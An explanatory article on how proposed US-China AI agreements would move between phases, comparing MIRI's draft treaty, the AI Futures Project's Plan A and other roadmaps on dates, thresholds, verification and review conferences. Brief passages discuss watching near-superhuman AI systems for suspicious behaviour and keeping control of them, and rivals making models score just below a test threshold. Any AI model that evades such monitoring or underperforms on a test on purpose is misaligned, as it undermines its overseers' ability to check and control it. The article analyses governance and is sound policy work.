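# What Moves an International AI Agreement from One Phase to the Next: Dates, Thresholds, Verification and Crises

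## What a phase trigger is and what it has to specify

Researchers and campaign groups have published several proposals for an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence, usually with the United States and China as its leading members. Most are drafts that governments have not negotiated. Some have phases in which governments first talk and share information, then adopt limits that each side can check on the other, and later loosen those limits once they judge it safe. A phase trigger is the event, date or finding that moves the parties from one phase to the next.

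These agreements concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train such a system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP, on specialised chips. The total measures the size of the training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Scher and colleagues favour limits on training computation because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count.

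Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. Confidence-building measures are smaller steps, such as hotlines and advance notices, that reduce suspicion without limiting what anyone may build. By late 2026, American and Chinese diplomacy had got about as far as confidence-building, with two agreements that do not cap the training of AI systems. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a notice from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the two leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI.

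### Why states would move in phases

A state that keeps to a cap while its rival cheats ends up worse off than if it had never signed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players fail to cooperate, though both would gain, because neither can rely on the other. It adds that parties to such deals particularly fear sharp shifts of power against them, based on evidence from arms control and the negotiated ends of civil wars. Small steps limit how much a state can lose at each step. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a set of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) see the same obstacle from the Chinese side. They write that verification problems and a lasting lack of strategic trust hamper talks on nuclear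 and other military matters, so they would look for cooperation in less sensitive areas.

The steps can be very small, as in the cryptographic escrow that Harack and colleagues describe. A state gives its rival a sealed digital record, for example of where its sensitive facilities are, which the rival cannot read and the state can no longer alter. Later the state opens single entries, either when it chooses or in answer to a challenge. Over the years, the two sides can shorten the delay between sealing and opening. The weakness is that the sealed record may be false, and this may go undetected for a long time unless the rival can pick entries at random.

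Immature verification tools are another reason to wait. Harack and colleagues estimate that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. They make several worst-case assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread one training run over many small sites. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on a scenario in which a US–China deal delays superintelligence to 2040, estimates that the monitoring technology for that deal is only one to two years away. Because these estimates differ so much, a treaty signed now could hardly specify the date when a cap will become verifiable.

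Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, which affects what they will sign. Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping has said that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a strong conviction about nuclear war led states to accept inspections that they might otherwise have thought too costly or too intrusive. A phased agreement lets a doubtful government promise to accept a cap if a stated condition is met. If that government expects the condition never to be met, it gives up little by promising, and a more worried partner still gains a commitment. However, the doubtful government may also be slow to admit that the condition has been met.

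An opening phase that lasts too long could make the later limits impossible to verify. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer states delay an arrangement, the more likely it is that chips will spread and that AI will speed up its own development, and some of these changes would make reliable monitoring impossible.

### The five parts of a trigger

Suppose A and B are rival states, with A somewhat ahead in AI. They already notify each other before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and their treaty provides for a later phase in which neither may train above 10²⁷ FLOP. (The figures are invented.) A MIRI paper describes a similar path, which it presents as hypothetical and not as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China first announce large training runs to each other, then negotiate a cap and test ways of checking it, and then put the cap into force. The paper lists what each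 stage contains but no event that ends one stage and begins the next. A and B have to specify that event in their treaty, and a usable clause has five parts.

A trigger needs an *observed fact*, such as a calendar date, a test result or an accident. A and B care about danger, but no instrument measures it directly, so they have to watch something that tends to accompany it. Finke finds that more accurate conditions for loosening limits are generally harder to verify, because progress in research or in society's resilience is hard to establish beyond dispute.

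The *measure* states the observed fact in terms that two suspicious governments can check. "More than 10²⁷ FLOP, counting all the training that one model receives" is much better than "a very large training run", which is too vague to check, though A and B would still have to agree on how to count a model that starts as a copy of another.

A *declarer* has to announce that the event has happened. A test score or an accident changes nobody's duties until someone with the authority rules that it counts, unless the treaty makes the change automatic, as it can with a date. The *obligation* is what then changes, for whom and after how many days. The remaining part is the *default outcome*, which holds if the event never occurs or if A and B cannot agree that it has. If drafters leave the default unwritten, it is that A and B go on notifying each other.

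The incident channel between the United States and China shows how much a real text can leave unspecified. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote of "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also do not name the channel's staff or the steps that would follow an alert. The governments may have settled these points in private. A telephone line can work even if they haven't, but a clause that imposed a cap after "an incident" could not work until they were settled.

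### Tightening or relaxing, automatic or discretionary

A tightening trigger brings in stronger obligations, for example by moving A and B from notifying to capping. A relaxation condition loosens or ends limits already in force, for instance by raising the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Finke, who coined the term "relaxation condition" in the context of a treaty that caps training computation, imagines raising the cap in a series of steps, and calls a condition that permanently ends the agreement a "termination condition".

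The same event could serve as a tightening trigger or a relaxation condition, but the incentives reverse. Suppose A wants to keep training larger models. Before the cap, A gains if the trigger does not fire; once the cap is in force, A gains if the condition for raising it is met. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy a relaxation condition regardless of its purpose, and acknowledges that other actors may try to keep the limits in place after AI development has become safe. Uncertainty also has opposite effects, since training continues without a cap if nobody can tell whether a tightening trigger has fired, while the cap stays if nobody can tell whether the parties have met a relaxation condition.

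A trigger of either kind can be automatic, meaning the obligation begins without any further decision, or discretionary, meaning it only opens a negotiation or a vote. The review conferences in MIRI's draft, which would be held every three years to assess how the agreement is working, are discretionary because an amendment would need consensus in an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The draft also has an intermediate form, in which a technical body may change certain definitions and methods unless the Council vetoes the change.

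In practice, these forms differ in what a state that objects can do. B can escape an automatic cap only by breaking or leaving the treaty, but if the trigger only opens talks, B can say no and carry on as before. Automatic triggers are therefore stronger on paper, but governments have good reason to avoid them. Finke points out that a state's view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than its views in other fields, and that a state with too little room to act on a new view is more likely to violate the agreement. An automatic cap that B signs and then ignores may do more harm than talks that end without a cap.

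### One cap, four clauses

Here are four ways in which A and B could write the step from notification to the cap.

- The date clause: "From 1 January 2029, neither Party shall conduct a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP."
- The test clause: "The cap shall apply from the thirtieth day after a model trained by either Party passes the Agreed Test."
- The inspection clause: "The cap shall apply from the ninetieth day after the Joint Inspectorate certifies that its tools can detect an undeclared run above 10²⁷ FLOP."
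- The incident clause: "Within fourteen days of a serious AI incident, the Parties shall meet to decide whether the cap shall apply."

The drafters would then have to fill in the rest, perhaps as follows.

| Part | Date clause | Test clause | Inspection clause | Incident clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed fact | The calendar | What the strongest model in either state can do | Whether the tools find hidden training runs | Harm from an AI system |
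| Measure | None beyond the date | A score of 80% on a secret set of AI research tasks | The tools find nine of ten runs that the states hide as a trial | At least 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage, with an AI system as the main cause |
| Declarer | Nobody | A joint testing office | The chief inspectors of A and B, together | Either state |
| Obligation | The cap, at once | The cap, after 30 days | The cap, after 90 days | Talks within 14 days; a cap only if both agree |
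| Default outcome | The date always arrives; if both states postpone it, notification continues | The cap starts anyway on 1 January 2032 | Notification continues with no end date | Notification continues |

With a date, the first three parts take almost no work to specify. Finke rates fixed time limits high on verifiability and low on accuracy. The low rating makes sense, since a date like 1 January 2029 doesn't indicate how dangerous AI will be by then. A and B will therefore argue only about which year to choose.

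The test clause tracks the danger more closely, but its result is harder to measure reliably. The model is on its developer's computers, and a developer that dislikes the cap has a strong reason to let it do badly. Under MIRI's draft, officials of a joint technical body would run such tests themselves in monitored facilities, and other states might receive only a summary of the results. Even an honest test measures only what a model does on the day of the test. Scher and colleagues note that a newly discovered way of prompting could make an old model score much higher, so a model could pass the Agreed Test months after its training ended.

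The hard part of the inspection clause is deciding who declares that its condition has been met. If both chief inspectors must sign the certificate, either state can hold it back by finding one more flaw in the tools. The trial is also a little artificial, since A and B choose which runs to hide and may save their best hiding places for later. The technical work can begin before a treaty, though. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

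States might all see the harm from a serious incident and still dispute its cause. Finke acknowledges that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer, yet rates the absence of AI incidents as highly verifiable. That rating seems too high when rival states have to make the judgment. Xiao and colleagues expect that as AI systems grow more autonomous and opaque, governments will find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. If state B's power grid fails after an intrusion by an AI agent running on servers in state A, the two states may disagree about whether it was an accident.

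### Three questions for every trigger

A phase trigger needs both an exact definition and evidence that all parties trust. As Finke observes, a condition can be unambiguous and still leave the parties without such evidence. B knows exactly what the 80% pass mark means, but that does not help B much if the only proof that A's best model scored 79% comes from A.

Either side might be able to manipulate the trigger by forcing the event or preventing it, sometimes without breaking any rule. A state that wants the cap might stage an incident or exaggerate a real one, while a state that does not want it might train a model to score just below the pass mark. Under the date clause, A could rush to finish a very large training run in December 2028 and keep the resulting model.

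If the certificate never comes, the inspection clause leaves A and B notifying each other indefinitely while A trains larger and larger models. A then has a reason to keep its data centres hard to inspect, and B has a reason to distrust every technical objection that A's inspector raises, even the sound ones.

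## How the most detailed roadmaps order their phases

The treaty between A and B has a single step, from notification to a cap. Published roadmaps have more steps, and the two most detailed differ on when to limit training. In the MIRI draft agreement, governments spend three stages building trust and testing their checks before they limit anything. In Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, they halt training first and negotiate the lasting rules during the halt. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

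### The six stages of the MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues set out their stages in an appendix, separate from the treaty text. They drew on how governments have reached transparency and confidence-building agreements in other fields.

Stage One opens with a joint declaration on responsible AI by the American and Chinese leaders. They rule out certain uses and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, financial systems and elections. The promise would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. Both governments also start tracking chips and AI research and fund early work on verification.

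Stage Two adds regular disclosure. Senior officials get secure lines to each other, and once a year each side gives the other a confidential account of its most consequential AI systems. The account covers each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of the data centres. It leaves out the algorithms and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which a rival would need to copy the model. The two governments also notify each other before very large training runs and deployments, which is where A and B began.

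In Stage Three, governments negotiate the limits, including a ban on training above a compute threshold, the transfer of chips to monitored sites and restrictions on some research. Meanwhile, they set up and test procedures for checking what the chips are being used for. Each government can therefore find out whether the checks work before it gives up anything important.

The treaty comes into force in Stage Four, which gives the world time in Stage Five to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. These include alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), economic upheaval, misuse and the concentration of power. In Stage Six, the world applies the solutions and builds superintelligence.

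Scher and colleagues state no triggers for moving from one stage to the next, though the contents of the stages sometimes imply a condition. Testing comes before the treaty, so the tests presumably have to succeed. But they don't specify what counts as success, who certifies it, or what happens if the tests fail. China could consider a trial successful while the United States asked for another year of work, and both positions would be consistent with the roadmap.

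Stage Four also depends, less obviously, on how well governments track large clusters of chips from Stage One. On the treaty's first day, inspectors are to begin monitoring every cluster larger than 10,000 H100-equivalents (one equals the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100 AI chip). By the paper's figures, a cluster of that size could complete the smallest prohibited training run in little more than a day, so inspectors who only started looking for clusters on the first day could be too late. Scher and colleagues therefore expect governments to be tracking the large clusters beforehand, and to have prepared secure buildings and trained staff. If the tracking is poor, Stage Four cannot start as planned, regardless of what the two leaders have signed.

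The last move, from research to superintelligence, depends on a scientific finding, but Scher and colleagues set no standard for it. They acknowledge that even the list of problems to solve may change as people learn more. In their introduction, they cite a public statement from late 2025 calling for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support, but they do not include that standard in Stage Six. It would also raise questions, such as whether Chinese and American scientists must both agree.

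MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists developments that might give governments the will to start the process: an alarming crisis or near miss, a surge of popular support for regulation, and a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers. MIRI does not tie any of them to a particular stage. They would also make poor treaty clauses, except perhaps the crisis. Beijing cannot measure how well American policymakers understand AI, and popular support in one country does not oblige the other to act.

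An outline without triggers lets governments negotiate each stage when they come to it, so they need not predict in 2026 what will alarm them in 2029. The drawback is that any of the five moves can fail simply because one side has lost interest. Scher and colleagues seem to recognise the gap, since their list of things to do now includes research on "trigger points" for bringing in safety measures.

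### Plan A: from alarm to a halt

Plan A runs year by year from the present to 2040. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence by ten years. The American government makes the choices the authors recommend, while other countries behave as the authors think they would. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors' call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

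The first phase is one of growing alarm. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo explained that Congress passes an AI transparency act in 2027, which is useful but does not stop the race. By 2028 AI has become so large a part of the economy that it dominates the presidential election. The candidates argue over five plans, and whoever wins carries out the one they campaigned for:

- Plan D is to race to superintelligence as fast as possible.
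- Plan C is to slow down by a few months for safety while staying ahead of China.
- Plan B is to slow down and also hold China back, by means that range from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes.
- Plan A is to make a deal with China for a slow, monitored increase in what AI can do.
- Plan S is to make a deal with China to shut frontier development down.

*Introducing Plan A* combines crises, or at least shocks, with an election date. The US government changes its mind after several "Mythos moments", a reference to an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, and the election determines when these shocks can turn into policy. Both triggers operate inside the United States. China agrees to the deal because it has similar fears about the technology and because it is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

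That last reason is itself a condition for the deal. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial guide that quotes the scenario at length, infers that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead. The United States must therefore be far enough ahead for China to want a tie, but also frightened enough to offer one, since a US government that felt comfortably ahead might see little reason to give up its lead.

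The timing is also tight by Kokotajlo's own estimates. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to notes on his interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The president elected that November takes office in January 2029. If Kokotajlo is right, there is about an even chance that AI systems will already be doing all the research by the time the first trigger takes effect. The scenario is slower because Thomas Larsen, who led the project, puts his median date for superintelligence at 2030, and because the group wanted a different year from that of its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

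Kokotajlo now doubts this part of the order. He told Lawfare that he may regret a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He would prefer the United States to pass serious rules first and then invite China to match them. He thinks voters want such rules regardless of what China does, and that American rules that work would make a deal more likely. He also expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China, since Chinese developers largely build on American progress.

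An advantage of his revised order is that its trigger is easier for China to check. Chinese officials can read an American statute and watch whether companies obey it, but they can only guess how frightened an American president is. The disadvantage is that the United States would be bound for a time while China was not. Kokotajlo expects China hawks to object that the United States can do nothing at home until it is sure of China.

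Once the leaders agree, the next steps follow from the deal itself. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops new training runs. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the old ones through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments then move the chips they find to licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit.

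A complete halt to training may be easier to check than a cap. Inspectors enforcing a cap have to measure how much training has taken place, but in a halt they only have to establish that chips are running finished models for customers (inference). Kokotajlo thinks data centres can be set up to make training extremely inefficient, for example by limiting the bandwidth between chips.

*A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* says the deal should go ahead even if the verification tools take longer than expected, although Plan A would then be riskier, slower and more expensive. This is the sharpest difference from the MIRI stages, in which the tests come before the limits. Waiting for the tests protects each state against a rival who cheats. Going ahead without them makes sense to someone who expects an explosion in AI capabilities within a few years and fears that more than an undetected violation,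 but a government that doubts the explosion has little reason to take the risk.

### Plan A: from the halt to superintelligence

Training resumes after a long period of negotiation, under a regime of "total research transparency" in which frontier companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. Kokotajlo describes research data centres where auditors from the United States, China and perhaps smaller countries such as Singapore make sure that all activity is logged and made public. Conversations with customers stay private. The plan advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, because a secret project could use them to start an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

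Training therefore resumes only when states reach an agreement, supported by working monitors. Delay suits a state that is content with the halt, whereas on the MIRI path it suits a state that wants no limits. A leading state that wants to build larger models would have to make concessions to restart training, and it would also have the strongest motive to abandon the halt if the talks dragged on.

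In the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities step by step, at the same rate and at the same time. Kokotajlo adds that they would pause at key points. In the scenario, they handle at least one dispute through hard bargaining, with Xi Jinping agreeing to ban a training practice if the United States does the same. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, objects that such a deal merely gives each side better information for exerting force.

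*Introducing Plan A* includes a phase of deliberate growth in its plan for delay, and gives several reasons for not staying in the same phase indefinitely. One is that treaties decay. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START lasted a few decades before New START expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years. China or the United States might also keep the missing 1.5% of chips running in secret, and by the essay's calculation such a project would reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms will make dangerous training possible on equipment too small to find. The essay concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

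These pressures do not require the parties to raise the ceiling in any particular year, but they make waiting more harmful each year. Rival states may also disagree about how harmful it is, because only a state that hides chips knows how many it has hidden.

The parties stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems outperform top human experts in practically every field while working faster and more cheaply. This capability threshold is a tightening trigger because it ends the growth that the deal had allowed. The parties stop there because the authors think people could still control such systems. The systems would work in heavily guarded data centres while other AI systems and human staff watched them for suspicious behaviour. The authors do not expect these methods to control a superintelligence.

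*Introducing Plan A* describes the stopping point as "around the level of top human geniuses". Two governments would have to turn that phrase into a measure, and they might disagree on which. AI abilities are uneven, so a system could surpass every mathematician while lagging behind good managers, and a state that wanted to continue could argue that the system had not yet reached the stopping point. Stopping at the first superhuman skill would be safer, but the pause could then begin years before the systems were useful for the alignment research it is meant to allow.

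The final step depends on that research. Once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems final authority over a few matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of everyday policy. Building superintelligence requires an even higher standard of proof. In the scenario, the systems begin building it soon after the handover in 2040, but *Introducing Plan A* explains that this timing is for the sake of the story. It argues that if the AI systems reported that they needed until 2100, people should give them that long.

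The trusted AI systems would therefore declare when the last trigger has been met, a role that the MIRI stages leave unassigned. China's acceptance of a judgement by an American company's system, or the United States' acceptance of one by a Chinese system, would depend on the earlier finding that the systems are aligned. A mistake in that finding would carry over into the judgement about the last trigger.

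Rodriguez and Cox note that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment. This fits poorly with the argument against waiting, because an indefinite pause would face the same decaying treaty and hidden chips, with far more powerful systems already in use and far more computing capacity in the world. To address the extra capacity, Plan A would make the new data centres easy to destroy, so that if the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the capacity they had at the start.

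The years in Plan A are not treaty dates. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan before publication, recommended removing them because readers would fixate on 2040 and miss the details. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replied that a scenario needs dates and that critics would have mocked one without them. Both points are reasonable, but Ngo's matters more for drafting an agreement. After the 2028 election, the only triggers are agreements, a capability level and a finding about alignment, and all of them could come much earlier or later than in the scenario.

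The moves between phases might also be less distinct in practice. Kokotajlo imagines the United States and China working together continuously, rather than just signing a large treaty. He compares Plan A to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact although neither government trusted the other. Officials who speak every day could settle many questions that a treaty would otherwise have to answer in advance. But the wartime allies had a common enemy and could see when they had beaten it. For the United States and China, the danger would come partly from each other's AI projects, and no surrender would mark the end of a phase.

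The authors put the chance that Plan A "or something like it" happens at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. In August 2026 the host of Lawfare's podcast reported that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% after that July's security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. His estimate for Plan D, the race, had fallen from 30% to 20%. The increase for Plan A is small, but it is consistent with the scenario's first trigger, which assumes that an alarming event makes a deal more likely.

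Many readers reject Plan A's starting point. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the scenario implausible because he does not believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Someone with that view would not expect the alarms of the late 2020s to persuade a government, and Plan A cannot begin unless they do.

### Proposals that stop first

Plan S can also have phases. The AI Futures Project, as quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, thinks the best versions of Plan S have two steps. First, everyone stops making frontier AI more capable. Then, after the world has had several years to think and to plan a safe path, development resumes. A stop is simpler to describe than a moving ceiling, and it avoids arguments about whether a new model is slightly too capable. But the condition for resuming is vague, because the proposal doesn't specify how many years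 the stop would last or who would approve the plan.

The choice between the two plans depends mainly on how long a deal would last. If the deal is stable and more capable AI adds little to safety research, stopping under Plan S is better. AI Futures Project leans towards Plan A because it thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about ten years and leave the world in another race. This preference is tentative. When a reader of the announcement argued for a much stricter ban, AI Futures Project replied that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

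Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, and expects that people and AI systems working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers. But in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says the attempt might produce evidence alarming enough to convince world leaders to switch to Plan S. Such evidence would be a tightening trigger during Plan A's growth phase. Soares does not specify what the evidence would be, and he thinks people are more likely to push on than to heed it.

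An older proposal, *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, also begins with prohibition. Phase 0, Safety, consists of national laws and institutions intended to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, builds international institutions so that these measures survive rivalry between states. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists develop the foundations for powerful AI that people can control. Each phase depends on the success of the one before. *A Narrow Path* puts national rules before the international system, much as Kokotajlo now recommends, but it calls for countries to begin at once, without waiting for a crisis or an election.

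| Proposal | Phases in order | What starts the next phase | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Joint declaration; disclosure and notice; negotiated limits with tests; treaty; safety research; superintelligence | A new decision by governments each time; by implication, successful tests before the treaty | Who judges the tests; what finding permits superintelligence |
| Plan A | Alarm; deal, chip declarations and halt; training under full transparency; rising ceiling; pause at top-expert level; superintelligence | Shocks and the 2028 election; agreement on the new regime; a capability level; certainty about alignment | How rivals would measure the capability level; how they would settle disputes other than by bargaining |
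| Plan S in two steps | Stop; resume | Several years of thought and a plan for safe development | How many years; who approves the plan |
| *A Narrow Path* | National prohibitions; international institutions; controllable AI | Success of the previous phase | How rival states would agree that a phase has succeeded |

### The state of official talks in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to a few measures similar to those in the first two MIRI stages. The channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September resembles the secure line in Stage Two. The November understanding on military decisions is closer to Stage One, in which the leaders rule out certain uses. Neither agreement, as reported, includes a pledge against AI-driven attacks on infrastructure, a yearly disclosure of important systems or advance notice of large training runs. The two governments have therefore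 started Stage Two without finishing Stage One, which is possible because there are no conditions for moving from one stage to the next.

In Plan A's timeline, the world is still in the alarm phase, before the 2027 transparency act and two years before the election that is supposed to decide the matter. Some of the pressure described in the scenario has appeared. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate any slowdown with other governments. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the petition. The two countries have not declared their chips to each other or halted training, and the agreements reported so far specify no event that would oblige them to do either.

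## Fixed dates, deadlines and review conferences

The simplest event that could oblige the United States and China to act is a date. Drafters use dates in three ways. They can set a deadline for reaching an agreement. They can write a schedule into the agreement, requiring each party to do certain things within, say, 100 days after it takes effect. Or they can provide for a review conference every few years, at which the parties may change the terms.

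If A and B have only promised to conclude a treaty by 2029, B can miss the deadline by prolonging the negotiations until 2030. A schedule in a treaty already in force, such as the automatic cap, binds B more firmly, but B can reject every change proposed at a review conference.

### A timetable for registering chips

The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes a schedule of this kind. Under Article V, each party has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and enter it in a register. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Each party must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before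 moving any AI chips.

An appendix schedules the work by cluster size. On Day 1, officials and foreign inspectors go to the largest data centres to stop chips from being smuggled out. By Day 10 they have followed sales records, interviewed construction workers and looked into sites that use suspicious amounts of electricity, including aluminium smelters. By Day 100 they are moving small clusters into secure buildings. The search for the smallest clusters continues into the second year.

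| Clusters larger than | Monitoring begins by | Time a cluster of this size needs for a prohibited training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

The last column shows how long a cluster would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run. The dates follow these times closely. If a state began a prohibited run on 1,000 chips on the day the treaty took effect, the run would still need almost two more days when inspectors arrived on Day 10.

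Unlike 1 January 2029 in the date clause, these dates have some connection to danger. Day 10 fits a calculation about how fast chips work, and drafters could repeat it if the chips or the limit changed.

The protection is weaker than it looks in the table, because each date is early enough only for the smallest clusters in its group. By the same figures, a cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents could finish a prohibited run in about 31 hours, but monitoring might not begin until Day 10. A cluster of 900 could complete seven such runs before Day 100. A cluster of 100,000 would need less than three hours, so even Day 1 could be too late. Scher and colleagues expect governments to know where the clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents are before the treaty takes effect, which would close some of these gaps.

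The article and the appendix are also not fully consistent. Article V obliges each party to locate and move even a 50-chip cluster within 120 days, while the appendix allows two years for finding clusters of that size. Part of the difference may be that the appendix expects owners to report their clusters by Day 100 but gives inspectors longer to find unreported ones. Even so, if American inspectors found an unregistered 50-chip cluster in Shanghai in the eighth month, China could cite the appendix to call it unfinished work, and the United States could cite Article V to call it a violation.

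The longer period probably reflects how hard small clusters are to find. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think inspectors would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. So when Day 100 arrives, neither government will be able to tell from the date alone whether the other's register is complete. This uncertainty matters less because a few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, and those sites come first.

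Scher and colleagues also considered putting staged dates into the treaty itself, such as ten days for clusters above 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those above 10,000. These would help intelligence services that need time to build up their search, but would also give states more chances to hide chips.

All these dates count from the day the treaty enters into force, but the calendar doesn't set that day. After it, though, objectors no longer benefit from delay. Companies that know Day 1 is coming can also install cameras and other security equipment beforehand, so inspectors only have to check it.

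### How far AI moves between reviews

The MIRI draft provides for a review conference every three years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes one at least every year in Geneva, starting a year after the treaty takes effect. Both drafts start by banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti expects the parties to lower that limit over time, because better algorithms let developers build a more capable system with the same amount of computation. A late review would therefore leave the cap too loose.

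One way to compare the intervals is by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Suppose the best system can complete one-hour tasks when the treaty takes effect, and this length doubles every four to seven months. The table adds the five-year interval from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

| Interval | Doublings before the next review | Length of task by then |
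|---|---|---|
| One year (Miotti) | 1.7 to 3 | 3 to 8 hours |
| Three years (Scher and colleagues) | 5 to 9 | 35 to 512 hours |
| Five years (NPT) | 9 to 15 | 380 to 33,000 hours |

After one year, the delegates would be discussing systems that could do between half a day's and a full day's work, and after three years, between a week's and three months' work. The range also makes the interval hard to choose, since the slow and fast cases differ by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and about 15 after three.

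These figures assume that nothing slows AI down, but a treaty that worked would slow it. The MIRI draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as large training runs, although Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may be impossible to stop. Miotti's draft has no article restricting such research, so its cap would lose force faster, which is a good reason for meeting every year. The full figures apply best to a phase without limits. If A and B spent three years only notifying each other of training runs, their systems at the first review would be very different from any their negotiators had known.

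Scher and colleagues acknowledge that three years may be too long, and they do not rely on the conferences for urgent changes. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, may immediately change the training limits, the size at which a cluster is covered or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. If the Director-General halved the training limit on 1 March and China withheld its approval, the old limit would return by the end of the month, so the deadline favours a country that objects.

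Meeting more often does not remove this difficulty. The review articles in Miotti's draft say that the parties will discuss the thresholds, but set no voting rule for changing them. Scher and colleagues deliberately require consensus so that short-term pressure cannot loosen the limits. The same rule makes the limits hard to tighten, and the Council's only two members could fail to agree at every yearly conference.

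### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

Two deadlines for reaching an agreement fell in 2026, one for dangerous AI in general and one for autonomous weapons.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set the more ambitious deadline. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow, and to back them with robust enforcement. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

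That gave governments about 15 months. For comparison, Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START nuclear treaty on and off for nine years. The campaign endorses no particular red lines and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them, so governments would have had to choose the prohibitions, word them and create a way of enforcing them by December.

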